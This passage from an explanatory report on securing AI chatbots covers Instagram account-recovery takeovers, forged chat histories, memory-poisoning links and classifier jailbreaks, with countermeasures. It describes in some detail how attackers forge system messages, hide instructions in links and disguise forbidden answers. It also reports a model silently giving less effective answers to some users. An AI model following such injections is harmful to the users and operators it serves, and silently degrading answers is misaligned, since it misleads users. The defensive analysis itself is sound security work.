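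Malwarebytes also relays a report of another attack on the assistant, in which a modified Instagram app sent messages containing hidden characters meant to manipulate the model. A text filter would be much more likely to catch this attack, because customers' messages rarely contain hidden characters.

### What the operator could see outside the text

The most useful fact was that the email address was new to the account. Meta's systems could have looked this up without judging the user's intentions. But a new address is weak evidence of malice, because honest people also ask to use one, often when they have lost access to the old address and can't receive a reset link there.

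Checking location became counterproductive once attackers knew about it. Suppose that 90% of honest users seeking recovery connect from the owner's usual area. If only 1% of attackers do, a match divides the odds of an attack by 90. If 99% of attackers use a VPN to match the owner's location, a match multiplies the odds by 1.1. A system that still treats a match as evidence of ownership then relaxes its checks slightly more often for attackers than for owners. A recognised device is better evidence, because the owner's phone is harder for an attacker to get than an internet address in the owner's town.

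The attacker took control of the account by changing the contact details and then immediately resetting the password. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by noticing the combination of access from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. The VPN would have hidden the new location from that system, but not the other changes. Meta's letter doesn't mention whether the system examined resets made through the assistant.

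Finally, the pattern recurred across thousands of accounts. Meta's upper bound averages about 450 accounts a day over the 45 days. Any one of these recoveries might have been honest, but a sudden rise in resets to unfamiliar addresses would have been hard to attribute to customers losing access to their email.

### Rules for the actions

These signals can be turned into rules that apply regardless of what the user writes. The rules below are based on an analysis of the case and do not describe Meta's practice. An "old contact" is an email address or phone number that was on the account before the chat began. The time limits are examples.

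| Request or event | Rule |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset link or code | Send it only to an old contact |
| The user asks to add an email address | Require proof through an old contact, a known device or an authenticator app |
| The user has lost access to all of these | Have trained staff check identity, notify every old contact and wait 72 hours |
| The user's location matches the owner's | Do not accept less proof because of it |
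| Someone requests a password reset within 24 hours of a contact change | Hold the reset for a day and notify the contacts on file before the change |
| The same new address or device appears in changes to three accounts in a week | Hold the changes and review them together |
| A reset link has gone to an address that was not an old contact | Alert engineers after a single case |

The rule on reset links would by itself have stopped the attack that Meta describes, and the rule on new addresses would have stopped the one in the video. Both rules belong in the software that changes accounts, because if they existed only in the assistant's system prompt, an attacker could try to persuade the model to ignore them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises developers to enforce authorisation at the resource that an action affects, and to require fresh or stronger approval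 for sensitive actions. It also recommends that each request for access establish on whose behalf the agent is acting. On Instagram, the assistant was acting for a stranger who had typed the owner's username.

The last rule avoids the usual problem with detecting rare attacks because it looks for a fault in the software. If resets may go only to addresses previously on file, a single reset sent anywhere else shows a fault, even if the person who received the link turns out to be the owner. A daily check of reset destinations against those addresses could have revealed the problem on or soon after 17 April.

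Holding a reset for a day is different because it will mostly delay honest people. Suppose that each day 10,000 honest users and 450 attackers change an account's contact details and then reset its password. Only about 4% of the held resets would be attacks. Under the earlier rule for choosing a response, the delay is still worthwhile if a takeover does more than 22 times as much harm as a day's wait, assuming that the notice lets the owner stop the takeover. A takeover seems likely to do that much harm to someone who could lose years of photographs and private messages.

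A notice doesn't help if nobody reads it, though. The Obama White House account had not posted since 2017, and nobody may have been checking its old mailbox. Staff can't rely on a selfie either, given the faked videos. An attacker can also avoid the limit of three by using a new email address for every account, so the operator would need other ways to group related accounts.

Strict rules would also undo some of what the assistant was meant to achieve. In December, Meta had reported a relative increase of more than 30% in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada. Some of the owners who benefited from easier recovery would fail a stricter check, and a hacker may already have replaced their old contact details. These owners could then recover their accounts only through the 72-hour staff process.

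### A bug or too much power

In its letter, Meta said the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in a separate code path, the system didn't check that the address supplied matched the one on the account. The letter describes a reset link sent directly to the wrong address, while the video shows the assistant linking the address to the account and sending a code. In both versions, the system did not require proof that the requester owned the account.

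If Meta is right, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as dangerous, and the attackers didn't need to persuade the language model of anything. Searching the chats for signs of manipulation would then have been the wrong approach. Engineers should have tested before launch that the recovery service refused mismatched addresses, and watched for violations afterwards.

Critics fault Meta for giving the assistant this power. "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!", Willison wrote. 404 Media saw an extreme risk in handing critical functions to a chatbot, and victims told the site they had no way to reach a human. Malwarebytes called the assistant a confused deputy, a 1980s term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its privileges. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity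 that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff.

On this view, no detector of manipulation is reliable enough to protect someone's account from a stranger, so the operator should either not let the chatbot transfer accounts or require approval from something the chatbot doesn't control.

Meta had published a similar principle five months before the launch. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses prompt injection, but its reasoning applies here too. It lists three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Under the rule, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent with all three in one session should act only if a human approves its actions or there is another reliable means of validation. The recovery assistant had all three, because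 it read messages from strangers, had access to accounts and could reset passwords. A working address check might have qualified as validation, but the assistant ran for at least six weeks without one.

The accounts with two-factor authentication are the best evidence of what went wrong. The assistant would reset their passwords just as readily, but the attackers failed because the login system still required the second factor. So an assistant can help the wrong person without disastrous results if another system checks the outcome. This fits Meta's explanation that a check was missing, but it also supports the critics, because everyone else could lose an account through a single bug.

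Replacing the assistant with a human would not have fully solved the problem. The Next Web assumes that a support agent would have verified the caller, but also notes that thieves used to get valuable usernames by bribing insiders at telephone companies. Paganini points out that an AI system, unlike a human agent, can repeat the same mistake thousands of times without growing suspicious or asking a supervisor.

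### Bots that accept false identities

Other support bots have had the same weakness as Meta's. In August 2026 the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire presented tests of customer-service agents at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes through which businesses pay researchers to report security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends. It doesn't include how many bots he tested or how many resisted, so the results don't show how common the weakness is.

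Several bots that answered email accepted a forged sender address as proof of identity. Some could then look up or change the account linked to that address, and in some cases the reply containing the customer's data also reached the attacker. In other cases, the mail system verified one address, but the agent used a different address from the same message to find the account. In one test, an attacker wrote under a genuine identity and still received another customer's profile. An agent could also mistake an automatic out-of-office reply from a customer's real mailbox for an instruction from the customer.

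Asking for more proof of identity did not always stop attackers. One agent required an emailed code before changing a phone number and limited the number of guesses, but an attacker could get more guesses by writing the email address differently. Automated telephone lines sometimes trusted the caller's number, which callers can fake, or asked for facts that were easy to guess. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire cite an account takeover in which the attacker only had to guess the last four digits of a social security number. An attacker who ran out of attempts in the chat could sometimes start again by phone.

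These findings suggest two more checks, neither of which depends on recognising hostile language. First, the software should take the customer's identity from the login or the verified sender, never from an address in the message, and should refuse an action if that customer does not own the account the agent is about to open. Such a mismatch would be a strong signal in chat, email or telephone requests. Second, the software should count failed attempts for each account across all three channels combined.

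Human approval had its own weaknesses. Some emails showed the employee a harmless request while the agent read different, hidden text. De Ceukelaire also showed that an attacker could put a fake earlier reply from the company's support staff in an email. The support software displayed the reply as a genuine part of the conversation, and the agent treated it as approval for a $4,200 refund.

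## Forged chat histories and prompts the user never wrote

Chatbots are vulnerable to tricks like De Ceukelaire's fake staff reply because a language model does not remember a conversation. Each time the user writes, the model receives the earlier messages again as text and continues from there. In an example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a developer writes the start of a knock-knock joke, including a reply the model never gave, and the model continues the joke.

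Software that scans the same text for attacks has the same problem. The operator has to establish whether a conversation took place and who wrote each part before judging what it means.

### Chatbot plugins that trusted the visitor's browser

Small organisations often add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made program that connects the site to a commercial language model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025). They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. When they visited 200 of the 10,417 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered. In *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the project, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues had searched a smaller part of the web and counted 20 plugins on 3,094 websites.

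Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, kept the chat history in the visitor's browser. The browser sent it back with each new message, and the plugins never checked whether anyone had changed it. Each message has a role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "assistant" for the chatbot's replies and "user" for the visitor's messages. Developers train commercial models to give system messages the most authority. Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages.

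The researchers tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because the forged messages used a more elaborate pretext than the plain request.

Kaya and colleagues avoided this problem in the laboratory by giving 11 models the same instructions in different roles. The researchers tried to make a shop's chatbot reveal its system prompt, write code, and send a malicious link to a company's staff through a notification tool. The basic system prompt in the table sets few limits, while the strict one forbids tasks outside the chatbot's job.

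| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Typed as the user | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (five OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Write code | Basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
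| Misuse the notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |

The strict prompt stopped every typed attempt to extract the system prompt or get code, but many forged messages still worked. It did nothing to protect the notification tool. In the two rows for that tool, typed attempts appear to work about as well as forged system messages only because the typed column includes Google's Gemini models, which misused the tool every time. On the five OpenAI models, typed attempts succeeded at most 2% of the time.

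A site owner would have had trouble discovering these forgeries, because none of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its dashboard. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it, and they left out all system messages. An owner looking into a strange reply might have seen only a harmless question above it. With three of the plugins, however, the owner could find the forged text in the model provider's logs.

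The researchers warned the plugins' makers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its own server. Another maker left the flaw in place because some customers' "workflows rely on the ability to modify messages", but added a warning to the log. The other six had not fixed it when the paper appeared.

### How to check a history

The simplest remedy is to keep the history on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation number, so the visitor has no history to rewrite. Kaya and colleagues suggest this and mention OpenAI's Threads, a feature that stored conversations for developers. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the interface containing Threads on 26 August 2026 and directs developers to its newer Responses API.

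If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can attach to each turn a message authentication code, which is a checksum that depends on a secret key. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the sender calculates the code from the message and the key, and a recipient with the same key recalculates it to check that the two match. A chatbot's server is both sender and recipient, so the key never has to leave the server.

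The code should cover more than the words. If *K* is the key, *c* the conversation number, *r*ₙ the role and *x*ₙ the text of turn *n*, the server can calculate

*t*ₙ = MAC(*K*, *c*, *n*, *r*ₙ, *x*ₙ, *t*ₙ₋₁).

The last term is the previous turn's code, which ties the turns together in order.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where a parcel is. The server gives this first turn the code 7f2a (real codes are much longer). The bot replies that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday, and the server calculates a second code, c419, from the reply and the first code. The server sends both codes to the browser with the reply.

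For the third turn, the customer writes that the parcel arrived broken. The browser sends the first two turns and their codes back with the new message. The server recalculates the codes, gets 7f2a and c419 again, and accepts the history. It then labels the new message as the user's, gives it the code 03be and passes the conversation to the model.

If the customer instead edits the second turn so that the bot appears to have promised a $500 refund, the server calculates a different code, perhaps 91d0, and rejects the history before the model reads it. The customer can't work out the right code without the key, and an inserted system message fails for the same reason. The server must also ignore any role that the browser claims for the new message, or an attacker could send the forged instruction as a new system message.

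This scheme still lets a customer cut off the end of a conversation. If the bot refuses the refund in the fourth turn, the customer can send back only the first three turns, whose codes are all valid, and try again. The server can prevent this by storing the latest code for each conversation. Someone might also intercept a customer's message and send it again. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) guards against this by having users sign each message together with the time and a number that the server accepts only once. By default, the server rejects a message whose timestamp differs from the server's clock by more than 300 seconds.

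In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested a simpler check that stores a hash (a checksum without a key) of the history after each turn. It caught all 126 altered histories with each of two models and flagged none of 600 unaltered sessions. Four older defences against prompt injection caught only 10% of the altered histories and flagged 35–50% of unaltered sessions, although the researchers tested each defence on only 20 unaltered sessions. The hash check failed in all 20 trials in which the attacker could also replace the stored hash. A keyed code would prevent the attacker from calculating a valid replacement.

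An unchanged history always produces the same code, so a history check largely avoids the false alarms that overwhelm other detectors when attacks are rare. False alarms can still occur when software alters messages for legitimate reasons, as in the customers' workflows that depended on such changes, or when formatting differs by even an extra space. Kodathala reduces the risk from formatting differences by putting the data into a standard format before calculating the code.

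A failed check therefore proves that the text changed, but not that an attacker changed it. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, suggests rejecting any prompt that fails the check and logging the full request. The log would give an investigator the evidence that was missing from the plugins' dashboards.

Anthropic now checks part of the history sent to its Claude models. Developers receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which they can send back with later turns. Anthropic's system returns an error if a block comes back with a system prompt, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. One of the company's reasons is that people alter requests in this way to copy its models on an industrial scale. But AWS's *Thinking encryption* notes that developers can leave out earlier blocks unless they combine this kind of reasoning with tools. If a history contains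 no blocks, this check has nothing to compare.

A message authentication code can't settle a dispute between the operator and a customer, because the operator has the key and could have made a valid code for any text. A customer's screenshot doesn't prove much either, because screenshots are easy to fake. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having both the user and the server sign the record. In the paper's prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

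### Outside text in a genuine conversation

Even an unaltered conversation can contain instructions from someone other than the operator or the user. Fifteen of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied could copy text from the operator's website, including customer reviews, into the model's input. The researchers asked chatbots on online shops about complaints in the reviews, and 13 of the 100 shops in their sample had a chatbot that could give the details. Seven plugins inserted the copied text as system messages, so a malicious review could have reached the model with the operator's authority.

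Checking one source of input does not protect the others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software that drops any saved memory without a valid signature, but an attacker can bypass it by putting the same false content in a fake tool result. The operator needs to check everything that enters the model's input, including messages from other bots.

### Links with a prompt already filled in

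Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. When someone clicks one, the assistant opens with the prompt in its input box and may act on it immediately. The "Summarize with AI" buttons mentioned earlier use such links to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory, a technique Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Like the abuse that Tay learned, a planted recommendation can persist after the conversation ends.

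In 2026, Microsoft counted about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links found in 60 days of email traffic. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Every prompt included a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and the most aggressive tried to store entire advertisements in the chatbot's memory. Free tools generate the links, so a company needs no technical skill to make one.

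Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The sample came from email, so it would have missed links that appeared only on web pages.

Microsoft published log searches that other organisations can run. These searches scan emails and Teams messages for links to assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, extract the prompt from each link, and check it for words including "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" and "cite". Another search looks for employees who clicked such a link.

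These searches can show that someone emailed the link or that an employee opened it. To learn whether the attempt worked, an investigator has to look for the planted text in the assistant's saved memories. The keywords will also match harmless links, such as one that asks for an essay on the future of farming. A company could avoid the keywords by writing "always prefer us" or by using another language.

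A history check would not detect these prompts, because the prompt really is the first message in the conversation. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes a stricter rule that the assistant saves a memory only if the user asks for it in a message they typed. The rule targets instructions hidden in documents, but a prompt from a link could pass as typed text. To apply the rule to links, the assistant's software would have to record how the text got into the input box and ask the user before saving anything based on text from a link.

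### From a logged prompt to a finding

In March 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating prompt abuse, its term for input crafted to make an AI system do something it was not designed to do. The playbook's five steps are to find out which AI tools employees use, monitor their prompts, restrict what the tools can reach, investigate suspicious activity, and keep the controls up to date.

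In its worked example, an imaginary finance analyst receives an emailed link to an article on a trusted news site. The link contains a # sign followed by an instruction to make the summary very negative. Web browsers do not send this part of an address to the website, so the page looks normal. But the analyst's summarising tool, which the employer has not approved, copies the whole address into its prompt.

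An investigation might start with a summary that seems oddly negative. The log shows the analyst's harmless request for a summary. The investigator then compares that request with the full prompt and finds the extra instruction in the link's address. Email records can show who sent the link. In this example, the instruction affects only the summary, but Microsoft also recommends matching the AI activity with file records, which would show whether the tool opened anything confidential.

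To confirm the cause, the investigator could run the same request several times with and without the text after the # sign. If the summaries are negative only when that text is included, the investigator can conclude that the link's author manipulated the tool and that the analyst did nothing wrong. The company can then block the tool or use one that removes such text from addresses.

The investigation depends on someone having kept the full prompt. The news site's logs would not contain the instruction, and an employer may be unable to see the logs of a tool it never approved. Microsoft does not report how often its playbook leads to a finding.

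### Malicious messages from real users

None of the history checks can catch a real user who types a malicious message. Signing each message identifies the sender but doesn't show what the sender intends. The people who took over Instagram accounts didn't need to forge a history. In the laboratory tests of chatbot plugins, more than a third of attempts to misuse the notification tool through typed messages succeeded. When Giovanny and colleagues put a false claim in the current message instead of the stored history, their hash check missed it in all 20 trials.

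An attacker can also type a fake conversation inside one message. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) points out that models process the user's message and the chat history in the same way. They may therefore mistake the fake exchange for a real one. The server would give the message a valid code because the user did send it.

Software can remove text that imitates the labels or format of an official instruction. Giovanny and colleagues tested two defences of this kind on one model. When the instruction contained the usual markers, the model accepted the false claim in 0% of its responses. When the researchers reworded the instruction without the markers, the rate was 48–50%, about the same as with no defence.

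## Anthropic's classifiers for single messages and replies

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of the classifiers that check users' messages to its Claude models, and the models' replies, for malicious use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed the first version to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need detailed, reliable answers about most of them.

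### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. One constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids helping anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions.

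A language model without safety training then writes questions for each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and train a language model on all of it to recognise forbidden content. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

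The first version used two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read the reply as the model wrote it, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Let *p*ₙ be the second classifier's estimate, after *n* tokens, of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply at the first token for which

*p*ₙ > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose τ is 50%, and a reply about laboratory safety scores 1%, 2% and 4% in its opening sentences, then 63% when it turns to a forbidden procedure. The user sees the harmless opening and nothing more.

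The user doesn't have to wait for a check of the finished reply, but one mistaken high score at any point cuts off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. They measured false positives partly on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The method could also work for rules unrelated to weapons. For example, a classifier trained on a rule against agreeing to a price might have stopped the one-dollar Tahoe deal. It would probably not have helped with the Instagram takeovers, where the messages looked ordinary.

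### The first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means attacking it with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic estimates that about 183 actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports it received described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. One seemed to succeed only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

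The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation, with many more permitted categories and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of this version with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that worked on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computation required by 23.7%.

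The 86% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In a sample of prompts from the red-teaming, only about 14% worked on Claude without classifiers, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The conditions favoured the attackers, since they could see from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, people who could keep trying took less than a week to beat a method that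 had stopped over 95% of the artificial attacks.

### Judging the reply together with the message

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through a long message in harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings. The input classifier then received only fragments, and the output classifier received something like a recipe. Anyone who read both sides of the exchange could have noticed that the user had set up a code.

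Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested one "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the message that led to it. It had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the old pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run.

Disguising an answer also makes the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two such attacks. The difference between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

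### Cheap checks before expensive ones

To reduce computation, the researchers had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses *s*, and a share *e* of exchanges gets the second check, the average is *s* + *e* units per exchange. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was about 0.43 units, with 77% of that used by the small classifier.

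The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimated 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With *s* close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges going on to the second check, the average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

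The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens, so one odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. When the score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone.

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

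| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, but the counts of failures are small. If the first and final designs were equally easy to break, a split at least as favourable to the final design would still happen by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

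Anthropic says that the final design adds about 1% to computation and that its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% below the original system's, using the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the reduction is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates. The savings in computation are much clearer than any reduction in refusals.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

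On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

An answer from a weaker model does less harm to an innocent user than a refusal, so by the earlier rule for choosing a response, Anthropic can accept lower precision. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

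Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. During the suspension, Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

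Anthropic first blocked almost all biology requests, then narrowed the rules. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these changes cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about their laboratory results benefited most, while requests in virology and toxicology still go to another model.

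At first, Fable 5 could give a less effective answer to someone who asked for help developing advanced language models, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic warned that users can work around a visible safeguard more easily, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a time. With a hidden safeguard, however, harmless users get a worse answer and have no reason to complain because they don't know it happened.

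According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about offensive hacking currently go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memories and search results, so they may flag text the user has never seen.

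The switching also makes Fable 5 harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because the classifiers blocked some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

### Classifiers that recognise the form of an attack

Anthropic's classifiers look mainly for forbidden content, while some other classifiers look for text that has the form of an attack, whatever the attacker wants. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a service for developers, checks users' messages for attempts to override a chatbot's rules and checks documents for hidden instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small model that developers can run themselves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the original version as sorting attacks into direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

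Detecting attack forms and detecting forbidden content fail on different messages. A plain request for help with a chemical weapon contains forbidden content but no trick, so a detector of attack forms has little to recognise. A hidden instruction to forward an invoice is a prompt injection, but it has nothing to do with weapons. A request for a cake recipe wrapped in an elaborate role-play is suspicious in form but harmless in content.

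In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured how often detectors raise false alarms in that last case. They put harmless requests into typical jailbreak wrappers and compared dedicated detectors with general language models asked to look for harm. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

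Ordinary customers seldom write in jailbreak wrappers, so these false positive rates don't apply to them. An operator who wants to detect people trying out jailbreaks might count many of these alarms as correct. The alarms become a problem if the operator treats them as proof that the user wanted something harmful.

Dedicated detectors caught more prompt injections than general models did. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the researchers had asked the general models to look for harmful requests, not injections, which probably lowered their scores.

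### False alarms on ordinary text

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared 15 prompt-injection detectors on 7,504 harmless passages from business emails, web pages and software documentation. It also tested them on harmless data that agents receive from tools in two test environments. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

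The table shows five of the detectors. The false positive rates are for each detector's standard threshold. For the recall figures, Liu adjusted the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. BIPIA is an older collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, BIPIA |
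|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

Meta's second version raises far fewer false alarms than its first. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard raised an alarm would fail at about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Yet in Waibl and colleagues' injection test, PIGuard had a false positive rate of 0.3%.

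Liu traces such contradictions to training. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, the collection on which it does well. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short separate prompts. PIGuard detected these 53 no more often than the others when they appeared inside the tool's data (52% against 56%). Horizon-Labs' developers trained their detector on inputs like those an agent receives, and it led on both agent tests although its training data included none of the test data.

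Liu's comparison included neither Prompt Shields nor Anthropic's classifiers, and the texts he used were not customers' chat messages. Operators would have to run a detector on their own logs to learn how many false alarms it would raise.

Large general models also raise false alarms when used as detectors. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 19–28% of harmless web pages when asked to look for injections. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4–5%, but its overall detection score was slightly lower. Models also followed injections that they could recognise. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate test.

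### What adaptive attacks mean for benchmark scores

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Recall measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore best treated as an upper limit, as Liu does with his own detection results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Fixed benchmarks also rank detectors unreliably. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector with a 10% better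 score on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

False positive rates don't have this weakness, because harmless customers don't adapt their messages to a detector. If the test texts resemble the operator's own traffic, the measured rate should stay roughly valid until the customers or the product change. An operator comparing two detectors can therefore trust a difference in false positive rates more than a difference in recall.

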